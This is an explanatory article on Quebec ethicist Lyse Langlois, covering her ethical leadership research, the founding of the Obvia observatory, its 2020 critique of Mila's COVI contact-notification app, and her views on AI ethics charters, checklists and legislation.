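# Lyse Langlois and Obvia, Quebec's observatory on the societal impacts of AI

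## From ethical leadership research to the founding of Obvia (to 2019)

Lyse Langlois, a professor of industrial relations at Université Laval in Quebec City, studies how people in organizations make ethical decisions. She is also the director general of Obvia, the International Observatory on the Societal Impacts of AI and Digital Technology, which she has led since it began. Obvia (OBVIA in older documents) is a research network of Quebec universities and colleges. The Fonds de recherche du Québec (FRQ), the province's public research funding agency, pays for it.

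Langlois speaks about AI both as an organizational ethicist and as the head of a publicly funded network that advises governments. Her evidence as an ethicist comes from interviews and questionnaires with managers rather than from computer science. In June 2022 she joined an expert committee that advises Quebec's minister of cybersecurity and digital technology. Saba and Langlois (2025) gave Obvia's advice to the federal government in *Consultation gouvernementale sur les priorités nationales en matière d'intelligence artificielle*.

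Langlois has taught in Université Laval's industrial relations department since 2002, according to *Lyse Langlois*, a profile by the university's data institute, IID. *Research*, a page on her own website, lists her later posts: head of the department in 2014–2015, associate dean for research in the social sciences from 2015 to 2019, and director of the Institute of Applied Ethics until 2022. Applied ethics is the study of what to do in practical situations, such as those of a profession. In October 2018 she received the Willower Award of Excellence for her work on ethical reasoning and decision-making in school management. Most of her early data come from schools, which matters when applying her conclusions to AI.

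### The TERA programme

Langlois calls her research programme, which began with her doctoral work in the 1990s, Towards Ethical Responsibility and Authenticity (TERA). The fullest account of it is a book she wrote alone, published in French in 2008 and in English as *The Anatomy of Ethical Leadership* (Langlois, 2011). In it, she describes being puzzled when, during a pan-Canadian study of the dilemmas administrators face, some forty of them told her they had none. She looked more closely at their employer and found that managers there had to justify every decision by standing rules, within a strict hierarchy. Some felt uneasy about this but admitted that it helped them shift responsibility onto others.

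Langlois concluded that the organization had stopped these people from noticing ethical questions. But their answers may instead mean that the rules settled each case and left no dilemma to notice. Her conclusion depends on her further claim that injustice and inequality were real issues there and that nobody raised them.

In Langlois's terms, the forty administrators lacked ethical sensitivity. Université Laval's *Promoting an ethical culture* gives her definition of this as the ability to question oneself consciously about ethical risks and challenges. People can have this ability and still keep quiet, for instance because they fear reprisals. In Université Laval's *Ethical leadership*, Langlois defines ethical leadership as "a social practice that allows for the independent exercise of professional ..."; the term does not refer to rank. Ethical decision-making is the process that leads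 from noticing a problem to acting on it. Ethical culture is the body of values, norms, beliefs, traditions and shared assumptions that guides ethical behaviour in an organization.

In *How are you Managing, Ethically Speaking?*, Lapointe, Langlois and Tanguay sort such cultures by what happens when a manager faces a dilemma. In an indifferent culture the manager handles it alone, and in a controlling one a superior decides. A supporting culture lets managers consult their superiors and then use their own judgement. A "capacitating" culture also gives all members a part in deciding which values come first. The researchers tested the scheme on the sixteen-member leadership team of a large Canadian high school that was recovering from an authoritarian principal. The interviews fitted the four categories, but the researchers had chosen the categories before coding the interviews and studied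 only one school, so the study is better evidence that the scheme is usable than that it is correct.

The same article makes a distinction that recurs throughout Langlois's later work. An organization can regulate conduct from outside, through laws, rules and codes that people obey, or it can rely on people's own deliberation about values. Langlois associates ethics with deliberation, and her later criticism of ethics checklists for AI follows from this view. She and her colleagues accept, however, that organizations may combine the two approaches.

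### Three ethics and one dilemma

Langlois based the content of that deliberation on a model by Robert Starratt, a scholar of educational leadership at Boston College. In the 1980s, moral theorists were arguing over Lawrence Kohlberg's account of moral reasoning, which was based on justice, and Carol Gilligan's, which was based on care. Starratt proposed in 1991 that school leaders need both an ethic of justice and an ethic of care, and he added an ethic of critique, drawn from the critical theory of the Frankfurt School.

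A person who reasons from justice asks what the rules require and whether they treat people impartially, considering both the common good and individual rights. Someone who reasons from care considers the people involved, their dignity and their relationships with one another. Someone who reasons from critique examines power by asking who benefits from an arrangement, whether one group dominates, and who decides what counts as valuable. Langlois describes a characteristic way each ethic can fail. Justice can be reduced to the minimum that the rules demand, care can leave a manager too close to someone to make a hard decision, and critique can become a habit of seeing abuse everywhere while proposing nothing.

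In *The Anatomy of Ethical Leadership*, Langlois works through a hypothetical case. Nadine, a human resources advisor at a school board, notices that the board has offered a part-time teaching post to Teacher A, although Teacher B has more experience and should have had it. Several thousand dollars and some seniority are at stake. The job starts in early July, when many people are away, and Teacher B has a limited time to file a grievance. Nadine tells her supervisor, who chooses to say nothing and let the time run out. Nadine then discovers that the supervisor is a friend of Teacher A, and that this seems to be an established practice.

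From the perspective of justice, Nadine considers labour law, the collective agreement, the seniority scale, the right of appeal and her own professional code, which requires integrity. The board has broken its own procedure and risks its reputation and possibly money. From the perspective of care, she thinks of Teacher B, who is unknowingly losing a post, and of other teachers who may be treated the same way and leave. From the perspective of critique, she considers the friendship and the calendar. Someone is gaining from an arrangement that works only while it stays hidden, so the board has to be open about how it allocates posts as well as correct this one file.

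All this belongs to the first phase of TERA, which Langlois calls knowledge. In the second phase, volition, Nadine has to decide which value she will defend and whether she is willing to act on it. Her willingness to act comes from the ethic of critique. Before the third phase, action, Langlois recommends what ethicists call the media test, which means asking whether one could still defend the decision if the press heard of it.

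All three ethics favour Teacher B, so the example does not show what to do when they conflict. Nadine's difficulty is one of loyalty and courage. This agrees with Langlois's research, which found the main strain between volition and action. People could see what they ought to do and still not do it, because they lacked courage or their workplace made it dangerous. Langlois briefly mentions a harder case, where care and justice conflict. A manager will not dismiss an incompetent employee because he is a friend of the family and knows the employee's finances. Langlois treats the delay as a failure of care, but she offers no general rule for ranking the three ethics. In the conclusion of *The Anatomy of Ethical Leadership*, she acknowledges that the model provides frameworks for reflection and does not prescribe answers.

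### The Ethical Leadership Questionnaire

In *Foreword*, his preface to the book, Starratt credits Langlois with documenting that real managers reason in these three ways. The evidence came first from interviews. Lapointe, Langlois and colleagues (2016) report in *An International Cross-Cultural Validation of the Ethical Leadership Questionnaire (ELQ)* that the programme gathered more than 200 interviews between 1994 and 2000 with Canadian school leaders about how they had resolved dilemmas. Langlois found that most people favour a single ethic, and that experience helps some of them to take in a second or a third. She then turned the material into a questionnaire. Respondents think about how they act at work and rate statements such as "I follow procedure and rules" and "I speak out against unfair practices" from 1 ("never") to 6 ("always").

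In *Development and validity of the Ethical Leadership Questionnaire* (2014), Langlois, Lapointe and colleagues tested the questionnaire in two studies, with 200 and 668 respondents. The larger group consisted of educational leaders from Quebec and Ontario, with almost equal numbers of men and women. The researchers divided it at random into four groups of 167, one for each step of the analysis. They first checked how well the individual questions measured what they were meant to measure. They then used factor analysis, a statistical method for testing whether answers cluster as a theory predicts. Next they compared men with women, and finally they related the three ethics of justice, care and critique to ethical sensitivity. The answers formed three clusters matching these ethics, and the questions worked the same way for both sexes. Critique had a statistically significant link with ethical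 sensitivity. The final questionnaire has 23 questions.

Langlois has relied heavily on that last result, and her website states that critique "predicts" sensitivity. That word calls for caution because the questionnaire records what leaders report about their own conduct, and people who like to think of themselves as alert to injustice may well score high on both measures. A correlation also cannot show whether teaching critique would make anyone more sensitive. The 2014 team asked for more replications.

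Two years later, Lapointe and colleagues compared the Canadian answers with those of school leaders in Israel (117), Malta (130), Sweden (about 260) and Turkey (460), and only one of the 23 questions needed changing. The local researchers surveyed whoever they could reach, and the team warned that these convenience samples did not represent each country's school leaders. The evidence for the three-part structure is fairly good for people who run schools. These studies did not test whether it also describes engineers who design an algorithm or officials who buy one.

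### The Montréal Declaration

Langlois moved towards AI in 2018, while Quebec was trying to match its strength in AI research with a public discussion of the consequences. The discussion's main product was the Montréal Declaration, a set of ethical principles. Université de Montréal launched the work on 3 November 2017, as it recounts in *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*. The organizers took a preliminary text with seven values to the public. They held 15 deliberation workshops over three months with more than 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders, according to Sharing4Good's *Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*. Some meetings took place in libraries and museums, including two in Quebec City in April 2018 that Université de Montréal lists in *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)*.

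Researchers from several disciplines and universities drew on these consultations to write the final text. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a philosopher at Université de Montréal, led the committee that developed it. The university and the FRQ presented the result on 4 December 2018, according to *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) by Mila, Montréal's AI research institute. The seven values had become ten principles, which Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists as well-being; respect for autonomy; protection of privacy and intimacy; solidarity; democratic participation; equity; diversity and inclusion; caution; responsibility; and sustainable development.

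Langlois played a smaller part in this than her later association with the Declaration might suggest. In Université Laval's *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, another page of her website, she states that she sat on the Declaration's scientific committee and helped validate the text in 2018, but she does not specify what the validation involved. In Université Laval's *Phare de réflexion sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2018), she announced that the Declaration would guide the thinking and research of the new observatory she was about to direct.

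### An observatory without regulatory power

The FRQ had been planning that observatory alongside the Declaration. On 27 March 2018, it and its partner, Université de Montréal, brought nearly a hundred people together in Montréal to discuss what the observatory should do and who should govern it. Fonds de recherche du Québec's *Le Québec jette les bases d'un observatoire mondial sur les impacts sociétaux* (2018) records that they included researchers from every university in the province, officials, civil society groups and people from the AI sector. A call for proposals followed in May. Université Laval's *L'Observatoire international sur les impacts sociétaux de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique* (2018) announced on 3 December, the day before the Declaration's launch, that the university had won. The FRQ would pay $7.5 million over five years, and Langlois would be scientific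 director.

This sequence explains why some sources date Obvia to 2018 and others to 2019. Quebec's chief scientist counted from the announcement. Obvia's *Our mission* dates its establishment to 2019, probably because its activities started that year. Langlois's website uses both years.

The figures for Obvia's budget also agree once they are dated. The FRQ added $15 million for 2023 to 2028, as Université Laval reported in *L'OBVIA reçoit une subvention de 15M$ des Fonds de recherche du Québec* (2023). With the $7.5 million from 2018, this makes the $22.5 million on Langlois's website, which therefore covers two grants and about ten years. Obvia averaged $1.5 million a year under the first grant and averages $3 million a year under the second. For scale, the FRQ's whole budget in 2018–2019 was $237.1 million.

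Membership also grew. Obvia had about 160 researchers in December 2018. Langlois gives 260, from 11 universities and 9 colleges, on a page that dates from 2022 or later, and Université Laval's *Une exposition pour réfléchir aux impacts de l'intelligence artificielle au quotidien* (2025) reports nearly 300. Members keep their posts at their own institutions. Université Laval leads the network, and since October 2023 a team of scientific co-directors has shared the work. One of them, the risk researcher Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin, took charge of measurement tools, monitoring and surveys, according to CIRANO's *Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin appointed OBVIA's new Scientific Co-director* (2023).

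Obvia's founding mandate was to study the effects of AI and digital technology on people, organizations and communities, to propose solutions and to inform decisions. In practice, it funds research teams, publishes, holds public events and talks to people in power. On 27 March 2019, for example, Langlois presented the observatory to members of Quebec's National Assembly at a breakfast meeting. She was scheduled to speak for seven minutes, before a general discussion of about fifty minutes, according to the programme in Scientifique en chef du Québec's *Le Québec face à l'intelligence artificielle* (2019). In June, Université Laval signed a scientific agreement with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that sets many policy standards (Université Laval, *Une entente de collaboration historique*, 2019).

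This mandate gives Obvia no power to inspect a company's system, demand its data, fine anyone or stop a product, and ministries can ignore its advice. Obvia is also not quite an outside watchdog, because in 2018 the FRQ answered to the minister responsible for the economy, and Obvia's mission includes supporting the development of AI in Quebec. In Université Laval's *Première mondiale en intelligence artificielle* (2019), Langlois recalled that from the outset the founders wanted more debate among citizens and a balance between social acceptability and responsible innovation.

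In 2019, just after Obvia's launch, Langlois gave an eleven-minute talk at TEDxQuébec about whether people want to live in a world where AI serves humans or one where humans serve AI. She used the image of a snail to describe the traces people leave on the web, and warned about the marketing strategies of large technology companies. She calls the talk the beginning of her commitment to research on AI's effects on society.

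In a September 2018 interview for Université Laval's *Menace ou opportunité*, Langlois had already cited the firm Cambridge Analytica's targeting of American voters in 2016 as a use of algorithms without any ethical or legal framework. She called for ethical reflection before systems go into use, legal regulation to accompany it, and training in deliberation for both designers and citizens. For large health data projects, she also wanted an ethics audit to check whether the promised protections worked.

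## The dispute over COVID-19 contact-notification apps (2020 to 2021)

During the pandemic, Langlois could apply her call for ethical reflection before use to a real system. In March 2020 the FRQ gave Obvia an exceptional grant to study the digital tools that governments were deploying against COVID-19, and Obvia formed a committee of researchers that included Langlois. One of these tools was COVI, a contact-notification app, which warns phone users that they may have been near an infected person. About fifty people at Mila and elsewhere worked on it under Yoshua Bengio, Mila's scientific director.

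### COVI's design

Most tracing apps proposed at the time would send the same alert to everyone whose phone had been close enough, for long enough, to the phone of a user who reported a positive test. In *Livre blanc de COVI*, Alsdurf, Bengio and colleagues proposed a graded estimate of risk instead. They cited models in which people start to infect others about two and a half days before their symptoms appear and are most infectious the day before they appear, so a warning sent only after a positive test comes late.

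A new COVI user would enter a profile listing their age, sex, occupation, existing illnesses and any symptoms. When two users spent time near each other, their phones would record the encounter through Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, and estimate the distance between them. Over the next two weeks, each phone would send the other a daily update of its owner's estimated risk. A machine-learning model on each phone would combine these messages with the user's profile to estimate how likely the user was to have caught the virus, when, and how contagious they would be each day. If someone reported a fever, for example, their estimated risk would rise, and their recent contacts' estimates could rise too, before anyone had taken a test.

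Users would never see the number, because the designers expected people to react to it in different and sometimes counterproductive ways. When a user's risk went up, the app would show advice that public health authorities had approved, and a user at high risk might receive a referral for a test. Mila first planned to use GPS as well but later dropped the idea.

The model also had to learn from real cases, so users who agreed would send their data to a central server, labelled with a code instead of their names. COVI Canada, a non-profit that neither Mila nor the state would control, would manage the server. Public health agencies would get aggregated results to help them decide when to tighten or relax lockdowns.

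### Benefit, testing and Bluetooth

Obvia released a preliminary opinion on 3 June 2020, based on the white paper that Mila had published on 18 May. Langlois's *Analyse sur l’application de notification de contacts COVI* (2020) is the second version of that opinion, dated 18 June. She drafted it with Réjean Roy, Guillaume Macaux and Eve Gaumond, with contributions from fourteen other researchers in fields such as law, computer science, engineering and philosophy, so no passage can be read as her view alone. Bengio's answers appear in boxes beside the objections, which makes the dispute easy to follow.

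The researchers first asked whether such an app would really benefit public health. Obvia's monitoring team had counted more than 70 such apps worldwide by the end of May, and early reports were discouraging. Nearly a month after Australia launched its national app, officials had reportedly used its data to identify only one person. Jason Bay, who led the work on Singapore's app, said no Bluetooth system was ready to replace human contact tracers. These cases did not settle whether COVI would help, since none of the other apps predicted risk from symptoms. Bengio conceded, however, that COVI's advantage had been shown in simulations and still needed a real trial.

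Langlois and her colleagues also warned against technosolutionism, the tendency to present technology as the necessary or best answer to a complex social problem. They took this definition from Jocelyn Maclure, president of Quebec's science ethics commission. Their remedy was ethics by design, which for them meant including everyone the app might affect in the discussion from the start, as well as writing down principles and protecting privacy. These people would first judge whether the project was worthwhile and then help set its aims and features, so that developers would be less likely to solve the wrong problem.

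Bengio replied that federal ministries and the Public Health Agency of Canada had taken part in the design, and that Mila had changed it at the request of health authorities in Ontario and British Columbia. A human rights lawyer on COVI's management was responsible for including marginalized groups, and the team planned to check that the predictor worked as well for them as for everyone else. The researchers welcomed this but did not think an expert could stand in for the people concerned. They were right by their definition of ethics by design, because the people Bengio listed were almost all officials and specialists. He had answered a different criticism, that Mila had worked without public health advice.

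The simulations drew more technical criticism. Mila had published few details of their assumptions and had reported no small-scale test in realistic conditions, whereas Switzerland was trying out its app with army personnel and in hospitals and regional administrations. Epidemiologists often calibrate such models to compare scenarios for whole populations, and predicting one person's risk is harder. The researchers thought COVI might make large errors in its first weeks or months, leading people to infect others if it underestimated their risk or to stay at home unnecessarily if it overestimated it.

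According to Bengio, user data would correct the model, and in simulation COVI sent fewer people into quarantine than binary tracing did. Those corrections could improve COVI after launch, but early users would still be affected by its errors. Bengio's first point is therefore an argument for starting small, as the researchers recommended.

Bluetooth, which was not designed to measure distance, was a problem for every app of this type. The strength of its signal varies with the phone, the shape of the room and the obstacles in it. Small errors matter, since a study in *The Lancet* cited by the researchers put the risk of transmission at about 13% within a metre and 3% beyond that. Bengio answered that COVI combined many uncertain measurements and gave a gradual warning, so that no single bad reading would put anyone in quarantine.

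This reply partly answers the objection, because combining readings helps when the errors are random. It helps much less when the same cause produces the same error each time, as when two neighbours' phones detect each other through a wall every evening. The researchers made a similar point when they called the errors highly dependent on context. Only field measurements could have shown how much of the problem the model removed.

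### Adoption, groups and personal data

Simulations of binary tracing suggested that about 60% of the population would have to use an app for each case to infect fewer than one other person on average. Pieuvre.ca, a Quebec news site, reported a University of Oxford estimate of 56% of the British population, or 80% of smartphone owners there. Surveys in 2018 and 2019 by CEFRIO, a centre that studied digital habits, found that 23% of people in Quebec had no smartphone. Nearly four out of five smartphone owners there would therefore have had to install an app to reach 60% of the population.

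The people without phones were also often those most at risk from the virus:

| Group in Quebec | Share without a smartphone |
|---|---|
| Whole population | 23% |
| Workers earning under $20,000 a year | 45% |
| People aged 65 to 74 | 48% |
| People aged 75 and over | 65% |

Bengio objected that the 60% threshold applied to binary tracing and that COVI's own threshold still had to be calculated. He added that COVI could produce useful alerts for whole neighbourhoods with far fewer users, because those alerts relied on aggregated reports of symptoms. He was right about the threshold, though he had no tested figure to replace it. But a better algorithm doesn't help people without a phone to run it on, so the objection about unequal access stands.

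Mila had taken great care to prevent anyone from tracing an individual patient, but Langlois and her colleagues also found no discussion of what would happen to residents of an area that the app marked as a hot spot. They feared stigma and discrimination against entire communities, a problem that Bengio's neighbourhood alerts made worse. Bengio did not address this in his printed replies.

He also did not respond to the researchers' points about Indigenous data rights. First Peoples in Quebec have their own protocols for research and for control over data about them, and many communities refuse data collection unless developers work with them throughout. The researchers thought some minority communities would see the app as one more form of control by the majority society. They could not tell from the white paper how Mila meant to collaborate with these communities.

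The two sides were closer on consent. Mila intended to check that users understood what they were agreeing to, ask separately for different kinds of information, and delete data after 90 days at most, or immediately if a user withdrew consent. The researchers wanted Mila to avoid asking so often that people would click without reading. One of them suggested a real off switch, so that the app could not later reconstruct where a user had been while it was off.

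They disagreed more sharply over the purposes of the data. Under data protection law, an organization should collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose. The researchers saw two purposes in COVI, warning individuals and supplying data for research and public health policy, and they doubted that warning individuals required a user's age and sex. Bengio answered that COVI had a single main function, predicting risk, and that age in particular was an important factor in the prediction. He described information for public health as a beneficial side effect. He added that users could receive warnings without sharing their medical answers, because the model could learn from the fraction of people who did.

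Bengio's argument about age was the stronger one, since the researchers were judging COVI as if it were an ordinary notification app. However, the second use remained a use even if it was called a side effect, and a person may accept one use and refuse the other. The white paper already provided for separate consent. It was still unclear which data the predictor could do without, and the researchers acknowledged a strong tension between estimating risk precisely and collecting little data.

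They also described an attack that did not require breaking into a central database. Someone could modify the app to record when and where each contact happened, then match those records with the daily risk updates. That person could follow the estimated health of a neighbour or colleague, and a journalist who attended the premier's press briefings could do the same with the premier. The researchers called this a "Little Brother". Mila's team had admitted in the white paper that it could not prevent the attack technically and would have to look for legal and economic deterrents. Another risk was that teenagers might report false infections and send a whole school into quarantine. This was easier to prevent, because public health staff could give each person who tested positive a unique code to enter.

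### Who should hold the data

The researchers disagreed about COVI Canada. Some found it hard to accept a non-profit replacing the state, as if Quebecers could not trust their government to look after them in a pandemic. Others thought a non-profit was the best way to stop the state from using the data to track citizens' movements. Langlois and her co-drafters printed both positions and attributed the split to different conceptions of the state, without saying which side Langlois took.

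They did agree that non-profit status guaranteed little by itself, since a non-profit can have economic or private interests and the privacy laws for businesses might not apply to it. They also wanted researchers outside Mila to have access to the data, which COVI's governance documents already allowed.

The analysis ends with four recommendations, which the researchers addressed to Mila and to public authorities and meant to apply to any similar app:

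1. Before approving or rejecting an app, a government should hold a public debate with civil society and community organizations. Participants should have the relevant documents, including the privacy assessment and the source code.
2. Developers should provide for an independent audit of the app's real usefulness, both to individual users and to public health.
3. A pilot project, perhaps in one neighbourhood or small municipality, should come before any large-scale launch, with success criteria that everyone knows in advance.
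4. If a non-profit is to oversee the data, a committee independent of Mila and COVI's other promoters should design its governance and identify suitable people to run it.

These four steps are mostly procedures for deciding, which fits Langlois's preference for deliberation over fixed rules. They leave the hardest judgement open, because the researchers proposed no success criteria of their own. A government could follow all four and still have to decide how many false alarms to accept for each infection prevented.

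Quebec's science ethics commission reached similar conclusions that August. Cliche and Torrès-Parent (2020), in *Les enjeux éthiques de l’utilisation d’une application mobile de traçage des contacts*, also called for a pilot phase, an independent expert committee and citizen participation. The two bodies' conclusions were only partly independent, since Cliche and Torrès-Parent cited Obvia's work among the most important reports on the subject, and Obvia had borrowed from the commission's president.

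### From COVI to COVID Alert

COVI had already lost its main chance of adoption when the second version appeared. On 4 June, Patriquin (2020) reported in *Federal government rules out adoption of Mila Institute's COVID-19 contact-tracing app* that Ottawa would not endorse it. His unnamed source attributed the decision to the amount of data COVI would collect and said that several provinces preferred a simpler tool. On 11 June, Bengio and Valérie Pisano, Mila's chief executive, confirmed the refusal in *Science and innovation in times of a pandemic*. They accepted it and credited the project with opening a discussion about privacy and human rights.

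Ottawa's reported reason overlaps with Obvia's concern about data collection, but there is no sign that Obvia influenced the decision. The first version of Obvia's analysis had come out only the day before Patriquin's report. Mila was still in talks with the Quebec government, so the analysis could still matter in the province.

Quebec then held something close to the public debate the researchers had asked for. The government ran an online consultation from 8 July to 2 August, and a committee of the National Assembly heard 18 witnesses from 12 to 14 August. Several Obvia members took part, according to Chaire IA's *Public Hearings at l’Assemblée nationale du Québec* (2020). Assemblée nationale's *Briefs tabled under the order to the committee* (2020) lists three contributors to the June analysis: Céline Castets-Renard, Pierre-Luc Déziel and Stéphane Roche. It does not list Langlois.

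The findings of the Commission des institutions resemble Obvia's objections. In *Consultations particulières au sujet d’outils technologiques de notification des contacts* (2020), the committee's members observed that nearly all the experts had serious reservations about the technology's effectiveness and reliability. Most experts also believed that the people most vulnerable to COVID-19 would have the least access to an app. The members judged Quebec's legal framework inadequate on data protection, informed consent and discrimination.

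Respondents to the online consultation were much keener. Of the 16,456 who took part, 75% said they would install an app, according to Gouvernement du Québec's *Pandémie de la COVID-19* (2020). People who choose to answer such a consultation are probably more comfortable with technology than the average Quebecer, so the figure is weak evidence of what the groups that worried the experts thought. On 25 August the government announced that it would not deploy an app for the time being, because infections were stable, but would prepare one in case of a second wave.

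Infections rose again, and on 6 October Quebec adopted the federal app, COVID Alert (Alerte COVID in French). Shopify volunteers had built it on technology from Apple and Google, and Ontario had used it since 31 July. The binary app used Bluetooth, without GPS or a medical profile, which removed most of the dispute over personal data. Poor distance estimates and unequal access to smartphones remained problems, and COVID Alert also faced the adoption threshold that Bengio had said did not apply to COVI. In August the government had promised security tests, including simulated intrusions, but had not mentioned a pilot with success criteria.

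Quebec therefore chose the app that raised fewer privacy objections, though nobody had shown that it would work better. In *Analyse sociotechnique des applications de traçage de la COVID-19*, Hogue (2022) argues that privacy also took priority over effectiveness well beyond Quebec. He says Apple, Google and their supporters made distrust of the state the main test of a good app and pushed aside questions of fairness and effectiveness. His criticism applies less to Langlois and her colleagues, who started from social benefit and asked for an audit and a pilot to measure it.

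CREMIS (2022), a Montréal research centre on social inequality, again raised the question of participation, describing COVID Alert as another technology whose developers had not involved its future users. Alerts were also less useful to people in low-paid "essential" jobs, who found it harder to isolate because they had to go to work in person and often shared their homes with more people.

Obvia meanwhile examined the apps alongside other digital tools. *Recension des solutions technologiques développées dans le monde* (Mondin and de Marcellis-Warin, 2020), to which Langlois contributed, catalogued more than 140 digital tools in over 50 countries. Besides tracing apps, it described how Polish authorities asked people in quarantine for geolocated photographs and how French pilot projects used cameras to check for masks and physical distance. Interest in tracing apps was fading by early 2021.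 In February 2021, The Conversation published "Trois conditions pour des outils numériques plus responsables en contexte d'urgence sanitaire", an article on responsible digital tools in health emergencies generally.

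## Ethics charters, generative AI and the call for a Quebec law (2021 to 2024)

The four recommendations on COVI applied to one kind of app. In 2021 Langlois began to consider more broadly what written ethical principles can do once organizations start building and buying AI systems. She worked with two legal scholars, Catherine Régis of Université de Montréal and Céline Castets-Renard of the University of Ottawa, so the positions in the texts from that period are shared.

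The chapter Langlois wrote with Régis is about ethical charters, the lists of principles that companies, governments and professional bodies publish to guide AI. In the abstract, in JusticIA's *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence for Humanity* (2021), they argue that AI shapes the ends people pursue and leaves them no choice but to adapt, and that governance is therefore essential. The half on organizations is close to Langlois's earlier research, and the half on law is close to Régis's field.

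### What a charter can do

By 2020 one inventory listed 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI. They converged on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility and privacy. Langlois and Régis count this convergence as progress. They also think it helped that the documents were not binding, because people could discuss AI more candidly than they would have discussed a bill with direct economic consequences. But organizations that endorse "fairness" do not always mean the same thing by it.

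Langlois's argument starts from the premise that a principle needs interpretation before it can guide a decision. Suppose a ministry uses an algorithm to choose which benefit claims its staff will check for fraud. The managers call the system fair because it applies one formula to everybody. A claimants' group calls it unfair because it wrongly flags single parents twice as often as other people. Both can cite the same charter, and somebody still has to decide what fairness requires in this case.

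Such a system is an example of algorithmic governance, the use of data and algorithms to steer decisions about people. In *La gouvernance algorithmique*, their call for articles for a 2021 issue of the journal *Éthique publique*, Langlois and Castets-Renard connect it to a "société du chiffre" (a society of numbers), in which every procedure and decision would rest on statistics. People are supposed to trust the numbers as objective, which the two editors consider an excessive belief in the power of algorithms. They list what tends to be missing when an administration adopts such systems, including public deliberation, transparency and any way of holding someone to account. They ask, for instance, whether the countries that adopted COVID-19 tracing apps had ever debated them in public.

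The most searching question in the call for articles is whether an organization can institutionalize ethical principles and still speak of ethics. Langlois and Régis answer with a qualified yes in their chapter. They call the process formalization, which means working out when and how an organization or profession can build a charter's principles into its practices. They admit that this can turn ethics into one more set of instructions, which they say many philosophers fear. But they think a charter can be both a rule and an aid to reflection, as long as people keep deliberating about real cases and those the system affects can take part.

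Langlois and Régis borrowed a test from the philosopher Jean-François Malherbe, who gave ethics three aims: to create spaces for deliberation, to give people tools for judging the ethical results of their decisions, and to change how they organize work and social life. The Montréal Declaration, whose scientific committee had included Langlois, addressed the first two aims, but they found too little information to tell whether it had changed anything in workplaces or professions. They thought *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineers' association IEEE, came closest to the third aim because the association had converted its principles into technical standards that might one day lead to certification.

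The chapter also covers the case against charters. Critics had accused companies of "ethics washing", or using ethics to protect their reputations and put off regulation. Langlois and Régis cite researchers who found that industry lobbies had tried to delay rules on AI, and they describe discussion groups in which weaker principles replaced stricter ones. Expert groups often included few ethicists and few people from poorer countries. Even sincere developers had trouble applying the charters. In a 2019 study that the chapter cites, 79% of technology workers wanted more practical help with ethical questions.

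### Checklists and ethical competence

Langlois opposes giving developers an ethics checklist. She explained why in a podcast interview about *L'éthique au cœur de l'IA* (2023), an Obvia report she wrote with Marc-Antoine Dilhac and six others. According to a summary by Université Laval, she warned that a checklist could reduce ethics to a formality. She called instead for compulsory ethics courses and for ethical competence, which she treats as an aptitude people develop through deliberation and continuing awareness.

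The argument is that people have to interpret principles, and a checklist doesn't ensure that they do so carefully, because someone can tick "fairness considered" without having considered it much. The quality of a decision therefore depends on whether the people making it can notice an ethical question, discuss it with others and decide. People can learn these skills, so schools and employers should teach them, and the teaching should be compulsory because those who need it most may be the least likely to sign up.

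Langlois's research supports the middle of this argument, since the administrators who told her they had no dilemmas worked under strict standing rules. But a checklist does not have to replace judgement. Surgeons use one to catch steps that a tired team might forget, and a developer could use one to remember to test a system on older users. Langlois describes a risk of checklists used alone, and her objection is much weaker against a list used to start a discussion.

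The case for teaching this competence through courses is weaker. Langlois had found that people often fail to act even when they know what they ought to do. A course can teach an engineer to recognize a biased system, but it does little to help her report it if she expects to lose her job for doing so. Legal protection or a different manager would probably help her more.

Competence is also hard to audit. An inspector can ask a company for documents or test results but cannot inspect an aptitude. Langlois's Ethical Leadership Questionnaire would not help much, since anyone whose licence depended on the score would know which answers to give. A company could also send all its staff to a course without changing its practices.

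Langlois and Régis offer a partial answer in their chapter by dividing the work between ethics and law. Laws are general rules that apply to everyone and that a state can enforce, and they let people know in advance what they are liable for. Legislators cannot foresee every context or keep up with every new system, so ethics has to guide conduct in those cases. The duties that someone must be able to enforce should therefore go into law, and the rest is left to competence. This division removes much of the objection, although the part left to competence remains just as hard to check. An auditor could at least establish whether a deliberation took place, who took part and what changed afterwards, but Langlois and Régis do not propose such an audit.

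### From principles to law

By 2021, Langlois and Régis thought that charters were no longer enough and that binding rules should follow. Participants in the Montréal Declaration consultations had already called for more legal protection, choosing it more often than any other policy. Langlois and Régis add that legal uncertainty can itself hold back useful technology, citing health professionals who resisted AI tools because they did not know what they would be responsible for.

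In the chapter, Langlois and Régis consider a general principle of justice too vague to become a legal duty, whereas respect for autonomy and the duty to explain a decision already exist in many legal systems. Some legal scholars, including Régis, had used the Declaration's ninth principle, on responsibility, to propose that doctors should have to get a patient's consent before using an AI tool, not just inform the patient. For international rules, Langlois and Régis favour a mix of binding and non-binding texts and a leading role for the United Nations, which is further from private industry than most alternatives.

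The chapter describes a problem with the timing of such laws. When a technology is new, governments have the power to regulate it but do not understand it well enough. By the time they do, companies have invested heavily and people have built habits around it. Langlois and Régis think charters helped by identifying priorities and educating policymakers before legislation was possible. But companies were also able to invest during those years, and some promoted voluntary ethics to gain that time. The chapter does not settle whether charters prepared the way for legislation or delayed it, and gives examples of both.

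### Tools for assessing impacts

On 1 October 2022 Langlois, Lawarée and Marcoux published exploratory work towards a tool for assessing the societal impacts of AI and digital technology. Such an assessment is a step between ethical principles and law, in which an organization tries to find out how a system will affect people. The work was exploratory in that it prepared for a tool others could later build and test.

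Obvia researchers had already produced a related aid without Langlois. In *Ethical reflection guide on AIS*, Marchildon, Jacob and Marcoux (2021) put open-ended questions to people who work with AI systems, and planned to keep revising the questions as users reported their needs and experience. Open-ended questions are harder to tick off than checklist items, so the format suits Langlois's criticism of checklists. But it also makes organizations' answers difficult to compare, which a regulator would need to do.

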